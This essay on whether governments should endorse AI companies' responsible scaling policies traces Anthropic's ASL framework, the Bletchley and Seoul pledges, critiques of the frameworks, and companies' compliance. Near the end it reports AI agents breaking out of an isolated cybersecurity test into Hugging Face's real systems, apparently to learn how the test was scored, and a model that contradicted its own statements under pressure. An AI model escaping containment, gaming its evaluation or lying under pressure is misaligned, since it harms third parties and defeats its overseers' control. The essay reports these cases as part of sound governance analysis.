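# Should governments endorse AI companies' responsible scaling policies as the model for frontier AI governance?

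## What the policies are and how governments backed them

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company writes and publishes to manage severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The company names dangerous abilities that a future model might have, promises to test for them, and commits to protections if a test finds one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and for a time people called all such policies "RSPs". METR, the nonprofit that first proposed the idea, counted twelve by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison it keeps up to date.

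Within six weeks of Anthropic releasing its responsible scaling policy, the British government had published its own description of what such a policy might contain. Within nine months, sixteen companies had promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish one. Whether governments should go further depends partly on what the policies contain and partly on how much these governments approved.

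### One framework, step by step

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded standards for handling dangerous pathogens. Riskier models get a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) and stricter precautions. ASL-1 is for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Catastrophe means something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

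An ASL-2 model might give a user information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of much practical use. A model crosses the capability threshold for ASL-3 when access to it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Where that threshold falls depends heavily on how one interprets "substantially". A model can also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it can copy itself and keep itself running, which Anthropic defined as succeeding on half of a listed set of tasks. Anthropic had no such number yet for biological weapons. It was still building the tests with outside experts, and it admitted that people disagreed about the threat.

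Testing a model properly takes time, so Anthropic promised to do it after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better training methods), and every three months to catch later improvements. It also aimed for the tests to give a warning early, when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoids the warning in one test can grow at most fourfold before the next, which should catch it before it becomes dangerous. This works only if the tests reveal what the model can really do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

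Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic must secure its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough that hackers and terrorist groups are unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone uses the model, world-class experts must fail to get help with weapons from it after dozens of hours of trying on each topic, with its protections switched on.

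If a model triggers a test before the required security is ready, Anthropic pauses training while it works out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, the company writes a better test, updates the policy and resumes training. If it was not, training stays paused until the company has defined the next level and put that level's security in place. If a model has already exceeded the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights and its executives consider deleting them. This is called an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place or stop.

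Anthropic makes all of these judgements itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting another of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic also allowed for loosening the limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was likely. Anthropic (2026) has since restructured the policy in a third version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI follow the same broad pattern. However, METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight.

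### Asking companies to publish

From weakest to strongest endorsement, a government can ask companies to publish frameworks, host a joint pledge in which they promise to do so, or require frameworks by law. Governments started with requests and pledges, and California and the European Union have since passed laws.

The forerunner was a White House announcement of 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments, which survive in full in an archive of policy documents as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised, among other things, to test models before release with some help from independent experts, to guard unreleased weights, to help users recognise AI-generated content, and to report what their systems can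 and cannot do. None of the eight involved a threshold or a promise to stop. Nor did the Biden administration present them as sufficient: in the same announcement it promised an executive order and legislation. (When researchers later scored sixteen companies on their public conduct, the average was 52 per cent, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*)

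In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six that did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government lists seven replies, including a late one from Inflection.

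Alongside the replies came the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of nine processes that a company's policy might cover. Six of them matched promises that companies had made in July:

- evaluating models and attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses
- sharing information with governments and others
- securing model weights
- taking reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders
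- identifying AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI

The government added "responsible capability scaling", which it listed first, along with controls on training data and monitoring for misuse. Responsible capability scaling is another name for the safety framework.

Officials broke responsible capability scaling into seven practices. A company assesses the risks before it develops or deploys a model. It sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific mitigations at each one. It fits those mitigations to the stage of deployment, since a small internal trial differs from an irreversible public release. It prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready. It shares its risk assessments with governments and other companies, and accepts internal accountability and outside verification.

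Some of the officials' proposals would have given outsiders a real role. Officials wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They suggested that companies consult government authorities when setting thresholds, because the risks fall on society. They also suggested that companies notify governments when a model meets a threshold and again before deploying it.

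The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations and said it was not mandatory policy. It left companies to decide which parts applied to them and did not suggest any particular combination of practices. Companies could still understandably read the paper as stronger support. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that the British government had "advocated for" the practice.

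Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of fifteen researchers, had scored the companies' replies against 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave two points for meeting a practice, one for perhaps meeting it and none for failing. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy when the government's press release said several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. Google DeepMind was still preparing a policy, OpenAI had announced one, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's, which was unfinished.

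These scores come from a self-described rapid review, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Nate Soares pressed that second point in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Soares unsurprisingly found none of the replies adequate. He thought most of the government's requests were fine, but that they lacked independent risk assessment. The government's paper did encourage outside evaluation, but companies would control the evaluators' access. Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody had to take the company's word for it. This proposal has merit even if one rejects an indefinite halt. Matthew Gray, who read the replies more closely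 for the MIRI piece, found little to evaluate in such documents unless a company says something plainly foolish. For example, he asked whether it mattered that one company capped its rewards for reporting bugs at $15,000 and another at $20,000.

Donelan, who had asked companies for their policies, chaired the Bletchley session on how developers should scale responsibly. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' notes, participants credited companies with significant progress but thought their policies had to develop further, in "months, not years". They also concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. The UK published the notes as chair of the summit and not as its own policy, so they bound no one.

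### The Seoul pledge

The request became a joint promise six months later, on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained more names in February 2025, and METR had counted four additions by December 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

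Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the wording. Each company sets its own thresholds at the point where a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples. It develops or deploys a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. And "in the extreme" it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below them.

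This last promise was the strongest commitment any government had obtained from the industry. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models breach them, so a company that sets a high threshold or assesses its model generously can keep the promise without ever stopping. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not agree on who would assess this. They could also change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

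Governments got a consultative role. Companies would define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They would also give those governments, again as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. They would explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks and whether each company followed its own framework. In one press release, the UK government omitted "as appropriate" and said that developers would take input from governments and AI safety institutes.

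Announcing the pledge could not have amounted to endorsing each company's framework, since most of the frameworks did not exist yet. As late as August 2024, METR had only three to compare. The commitments also included no step at which a government would read a finished framework and approve it or send it back. The world leaders at Seoul were also careful not to endorse the commitments. In their joint declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they "support" the creation of AI safety institutes and "welcome" a statement on scientific cooperation, but only "note" the companies' commitments.

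The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, endorsed the safety framework quite warmly as a type of document but left the contents to the companies. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the companies' pledge set a precedent for global standards, and the South Korean minister Lee Jong-Ho expected it to become best practice across the industry. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher leading the summits' scientific report, welcomed the pledge in the same release but thought it would "obviously" need regulation alongside it. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department, for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

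### The governments' own thresholds

Governments made their own promise at Seoul that could have filled that gap. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without adequate mitigation. They singled out models that meaningfully help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to determine where risks become severe. Shared public thresholds would have let anyone check whether a company had set its own too high.

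By the time the summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and changed its priorities. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI. The newsletter Transformer obtained the summit statement early and reported in *Leaked* that it built on none of the commitments from earlier summits, including the threshold promise. In the final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, participants set out to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial safety commitments in it. The United States and Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, declined to sign.

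The United States rejoined the signatories at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It and China were among 86 countries that signed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments to regulate, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Companies also made new voluntary pledges there, but the first concerned gathering evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP in a report carried by the Khaleej Times that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises".

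In March 2026, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* suggested that a new United Nations forum could propose compatible safety frameworks and benchmarking criteria to guide national regulators. The ministers at Seoul had set themselves a similar task, and by then their deadline had passed a year earlier.

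## The arguments for and against government endorsement

Governments had no public thresholds of their own, so they could endorse only what companies had written. Researchers had been debating whether that was wise since October 2023, in the weeks before the Bletchley summit, with much of the debate on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers. Some wanted governments to back the policies as a step towards law. Others thought the policies' design was wrong from the start, and still others feared that official backing would let companies and legislators relax.

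### A step towards law

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the original case. At the time, some people thought AI might soon be catastrophic and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it far too early to worry. Under if-then commitments, development halts only if tests find dangerous abilities. Both groups should be able to accept this without giving in, provided the tests are accurate. METR admitted that accuracy was not assured, since the science was very new and perhaps nobody could build tests that caught real warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

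METR also thought that frameworks would give governments something to build on. A law that restricts models based on test results has to specify a huge number of details, such as which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections each ability requires. Companies can try out answers within months and drop the ones that fail. METR hoped that several companies would adopt frameworks, that outsiders would compare and criticise them, and that regulators would then have tested methods and experienced people to hire. It did not expect regulators to copy the frameworks, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

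Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument to the governments at Bletchley. Developers can predict that models will improve as computing power grows, but not when a model will acquire a particular skill. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously sprout a rocket boost. He offered Anthropic's policy as a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best elements of each company's policy into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

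Amodei, the best-known advocate of the prototype, had an interest in governments waiting for it to mature, because his company writes its own rules in the meantime. But his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that governments should now move on from the prototype, which is some evidence that he was sincere. He writes that the shape of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Now that "the risks are clearly here", he wants outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Government could block a model that failed.

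Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), give another reason to keep frameworks flexible. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), they do not expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose as models improve, and they warn the industry against settling on one approach too early. A law that had fixed the thresholds of 2023 would presumably be outdated by now. But they don't treat this as a reason to avoid law. Anthropic says competition prevents it from being much more careful than its competitors, and Williams and Freund reply that a company with that problem should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

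METR anticipated that a framework could make the world less safe if careful companies slowed down and reckless ones didn't. It therefore suggested an exemption that would let a company keep scaling if it thought its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

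SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, called this a "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitment meaningless. Every AI company believes it is one of the responsible ones, so every company could use the exemption. Having to admit this to the government wouldn't deter companies much if the government was so inattentive that a company had to step in. SaferAI has the stronger argument where voluntary policies are concerned. METR would probably not mind conceding this, since it concluded that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

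### Conditional and open-ended pauses

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the bolder claim that if-then commitments were the best available way to pause AI development. He was criticizing campaigns such as that of the Future of Life Institute, which asked companies in a March 2023 open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

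Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should write that condition into a policy and campaign for it. He said companies and governments would find this easier to accept, because companies would give up possible future profits rather than products they sell today. It would also tie the pause to a danger that people can see. Once most companies had signed up, governments would have the familiar job of making the rest comply.

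Hubinger described how responsible scaling policies might work well. Companies would commit to stop scaling when their models reached certain capabilities, and governments would turn those commitments into binding law. At first, tests would only need to show what a model *could* do if it tried, which Hubinger thought researchers already knew how to measure. Once a model could plausibly seize control from humans, tests would need to show what it *would* do, and nobody knew how to test that. Hubinger wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for this missing test, so that companies would have to stop until researchers understood models well enough to fill it.

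Supporters of the letter replied that it did have an exit condition, since companies should resume once they could show that the danger had passed. They said the lack of a benchmark for this in 2023 was why companies should stop. They also didn't trust any company to decide when to end its own pause, because the competition that made it reluctant to pause would also push it to resume. Others argued that Hubinger was too confident in the tests, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of an existing model, such as giving it tools or prompting it to reason step by step. A model that passes today might therefore fail in six months. Hubinger conceded that he had put the point too strongly, but thought companies could manage the problem by restricting who used their largest models.

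Hubinger seems right that a pause needs an exit condition, but it doesn't follow that the company should write that condition or decide when it has been met. His argument is much more convincing for policies that governments enforce than for voluntary ones, and some readers who reread it in 2025 thought he hadn't clearly distinguished the two.

### SaferAI's objection to the design

SaferAI's main complaint in 2023 was that the frameworks skipped the first step of risk management. In other dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, wants reactor designs in which the core would be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years. The company then lists what could go wrong and estimates the likelihood and severity of each possibility. It reduces the risks until they fall within the limit,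 keeps checking that they stay there, and reports to the people exposed. AI companies instead name a worrying ability and attach protections to it, without stating how much risk remains or how much would be too much.

SaferAI took an example from METR, whose sample threshold for biological weapons was a model that let most people with a life sciences degree do as well as specialists with PhDs. Nobody can say whether the threshold should be most of these people or only a tenth of them without first deciding what chance of a catastrophe is tolerable.

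Vague words cause the same trouble. Anthropic's policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If such a model proved able to do so, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had just been unlucky.

In a hypothetical case, a company's framework requires a filter on any model that can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. The filter must stop 99 per cent of the people who try to misuse the model. The company's new model crosses this threshold, so the company builds the filter, and outside testers confirm that it works. Having kept all its promises, the company puts the model on sale.

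Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get this help and ten of them get past the filter. If each of the ten has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over a decade. If only 100 people try, the chance is about 0.2 per cent a year. The company complies equally well in both cases, and it never has to determine which case applies or whether the public would accept either risk.

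SaferAI also objected that the frameworks included no systematic search for dangers that nobody had thought of. The engineers at Chernobyl, for example, had believed their accident was impossible. SaferAI considered the name misleading as well, because "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue and that it can be responsible. It thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a better description if a company couldn't rule out a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

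Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the policies, partly agreed. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good policies, properly implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. That could still leave a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing such a risk was not "responsible".

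SaferAI wanted companies to start from existing risk management standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. It admitted that experts from other industries considered these weak, but they at least began with the right question. It also proposed to:

- rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments"
- state in each one that it was not a recommendation for public policy, and point to measures that would be sufficient
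- have an independent panel estimate the yearly chance that a given state steals an ASL-3 model, what would follow from a theft, and how likely a catastrophe is before the next level's tests give a warning

The panel would do much the same job as the independent actuaries whom Nate Soares wanted.

One objection is that nobody can calculate such numbers for AI, so companies would make them up. SaferAI answered that nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they had few accidents to learn from, and got better at estimating by doing it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (MIRI, 2025). They argue that people will dispute any figure a company publishes, and that inviting such criticism is largely the point of publishing one. This is fair, though a company could pick whichever guesses produced a comfortable answer.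 In the invented example, the result depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, and nobody knows either. Even so, critics can challenge a published guess more easily than the word "unlikely".

Hubinger found the critique frustrating for a different reason. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but he thought the important disagreement was about whether putting them into law would make better laws easier to pass later. He expected it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new chances to act. SaferAI doubted that there was time. It knew of no industry that had raised its standards substantially within five years, and aviation had taken decades, improving after each of many crashes.

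SaferAI's assessment has barely changed since then. In a study for SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say how probable such harm could be before it became unacceptable. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

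These scores deserve some caution. SaferAI derived the criteria from its own model of good risk management, so companies that reject the model will score badly, and the scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did. However, other reviewers have found similar gaps. Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating it. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were slightly less critical, saying that the frameworks "sometimes" lacked quantitative thresholds. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute is neutral, since both have called for a halt to frontier development.

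In 2023 SaferAI wanted to drop the frameworks' core principles and start again from existing standards. It now proposes a milder remedy, with Stelling and colleagues suggesting improvements to each framework. They calculate that a company could score 51 per cent just by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion. Most of the available gains are in governance, where companies can adopt the audits and risk committees that banks use. On setting and measuring risk, even the combined best practice scores only 28 per cent, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet. The low score gives some support to a LessWrong commenter who argued in 2023 that METR and Anthropic hadn't been reckless, and that writing a good framework was a hard, unsolved problem. It's also a reason for governments not to treat the frameworks as finished.

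### Whether endorsement takes the pressure off

Many pause advocates would have objected even to a well-designed framework, because they thought companies had already gone too far. One argued that if each tenfold increase in computing power brings even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, each increase kills 80 million people in expectation, without their consent. Someone who believes this will see a policy of scaling until a test fails as permission to continue. On this view, government approval makes the policy more dangerous, because a company that keeps scaling can say it is following the official model.

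Christiano thought that a durable, enforced global pause that also covered computer chip production would reduce risk more than any company policy, but he considered it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure that a pause in the West alone would help, because development could move to countries with laxer rules, and companies could catch up quickly afterwards using chips that had accumulated during the pause. A critic replied that nobody had found a historical example of a technology catching up in this way. Christiano still wanted governments to require stronger protections before companies trained larger models, even if this meant temporary pauses.

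A narrower worry, raised repeatedly on LessWrong, was that policymakers would form too favourable a picture of these policies. Advocates would describe an ideal policy, with named tests, fixed scores and safeguards that the company had good reason to trust. Policymakers would then assume that a real policy was similar, even though it left the tests unfinished and promised to define the higher levels later. One critic said he wouldn't have minded if advocates had told governments bluntly that the field was immature, that voluntary commitments were clearly insufficient, and that these policies were their best guesses in case no regulation came.

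On 26 October 2023, after complaints from readers, METR edited its page about responsible scaling policies to say that it didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". The forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, which uses METR's name at the time, quotes an earlier, stronger version of another sentence. In that version, adopting a policy should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling becomes too dangerous. On the edited page, it should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so. The change is small, but a minister who had read only the first version might well have thought the problem was already being dealt with.

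One commenter told Hubinger that policies that only looked adequate to governments would be much worse than plainly inadequate ones. Hubinger shared the worry, but he thought people should respond by campaigning for better policies and should keep pressing governments to act. He wanted governments to make the policies mandatory for every company, ideally in a stronger form than the companies had chosen. His opponents found this hard to reconcile with his description of pause campaigns as vague and impossible to act on. They thought that respected researchers who call a moratorium unrealistic help make it unrealistic.

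Critics of corporate self-regulation also object to companies writing the rules. One reader told Christiano that the policies "support regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to constrain it. On this view, Anthropic invented a risk framework, ignored more thorough ones, and would now lobby governments to impose its own, which would reassure the public without making it safer. Christiano would presumably reply that he had mostly recommended the policies where he thought the alternative was less action. This is a reasonable defence if he judged the alternatives correctly. He accepted that condition, writing that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

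Another question is who may decide how much risk the public should bear. Hubinger did not trust "the global median voter" to judge whether further scaling was safe, and preferred "rigorous technical standards" to "nebulous democratic standards". He has a point about measurement, since voters can't tell whether a model could help someone make a virus. But after experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, somebody still has to decide whether it is worth taking, and AI experts have no special authority to decide that for everyone else. At present companies make this decision alone. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that any of the twelve companies had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Christiano thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer.

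Hardly anyone in the debate thought that voluntary policies were enough. METR, Amodei, Christiano and Hubinger all said that governments would have to regulate. They disagree with their critics mainly about two factual questions, and in 2023 both sides were guessing at the answers.

One question is whether a company will keep a limit it set for itself once the limit becomes expensive. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said the core promise of Anthropic's policy was that if the company believed its models had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them" (*Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, AI Now Institute). Endorsing such promises offers real protection while legislators catch up if companies keep them, but very little if they don't.

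The other question is whether endorsement leads to binding law or replaces it. A later LessWrong comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* offers some support for both sides. The commenter thought that Anthropic's policy had probably done a lot to bring about the Seoul pledge and a California safety bill, but also that Anthropic had misled people about how firmly it had promised to pause.

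## Whether companies have kept to their policies

The most thorough check on companies' safety promises covers the eight commitments they made to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff handle its model weights, and scores sixteen companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was just over 50 per cent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60 per cent.

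The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, some of the companies hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores are therefore a better guide to what companies disclose than to what they do. The researchers blamed the lack of evidence partly on the White House, which had set up no way to monitor the commitments. They suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done to meet each one.

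One part of the Seoul pledge was easier to check, because each company had promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, in December 2025, METR listed twelve frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none on its list. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August 2025.

It is much easier for outsiders to tell whether a company has a framework than whether it follows it. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can break it, interpret a vague clause in its own favour, or rewrite it. Outsiders can spot a rewrite if the company publishes the new text, and a favourable interpretation if the company explains how it understood the clause. They often learn of a breach only when the company admits it.

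In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its policy in several ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to give the early warning it had promised, because it didn't know how to make such predictions with confidence. Anthropic thought these lapses had created very little danger, and for the models of 2024 that is probably right. But outsiders would have struggled to discover most of the lapses. Anthropic also fixed some of the problems by relaxing the rules, allowing itself six months between tests instead of three.

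### Safeguards and pauses

Anthropic kept its most important early promise when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These include filters that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it applies the safeguards even when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A less committed company could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

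That month, however, Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It published the amendment and described it as a minor revision, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the standard without the change.

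Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and says some companies have since added filters like its own. This may well be true, although the British government was asking the same companies for such policies at the time.

OpenAI has twice briefly paused some of its training. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

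OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt when a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger and the company hasn't worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI attributed its September pause to the internet access, not to a Critical model, so the framework doesn't seem to have required that pause. There is also no clear sign that it required the August one. The pauses show that a leading company will stop for a week or two when it's worried, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for months because a model had crossed a threshold.

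### Disputed releases

The clearest apparent breach is xAI's. Its August 2025 framework set a numerical limit on a model's behaviour, which is rare. The limit used MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as true, and xAI said its models should do so less than half the time. Later that month xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, and reported a rate well above half. Honesty under pressure arguably matters less in a coding tool than in a general assistant, but xAI chose the limit itself. Outsiders could spot the discrepancy only because xAI had picked a public test, set a number and published the result.

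In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and accused OpenAI of releasing it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't think this one could do. Even if OpenAI had always meant that, a rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what the rule means when it releases a model.

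Critics also questioned Google's testing of an updated Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer reasoning before it answers. Upgrades like this are difficult to cover in any framework because extra reasoning time can make a model more capable even if the company hasn't trained a new one. The company then has to decide whether the upgrade needs its own tests.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test broke into the platform's real systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. If the agents' models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI should have halted development.

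Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, that was not meant to be part of the test. But one break-in doesn't show that they could get into many well-defended systems, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was well defended. It's also unclear how to apply a threshold for one model to hundreds of agents working together. So the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored its threshold, but OpenAI decides how to interpret the threshold and is also the company that would have to halt if a model met it.

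### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a more fundamental change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removes that commitment. Anthropic also used to specify safeguards two levels ahead of its current models and now specifies them only for the next level. It had committed to protecting future model weights against theft by states, but now presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry.

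Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. It originally covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy, from October 2024, made it much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could easily have met this condition. SaferAI had warned in 2023 that any company could use an exemption of this kind. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but it was in a footnote. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

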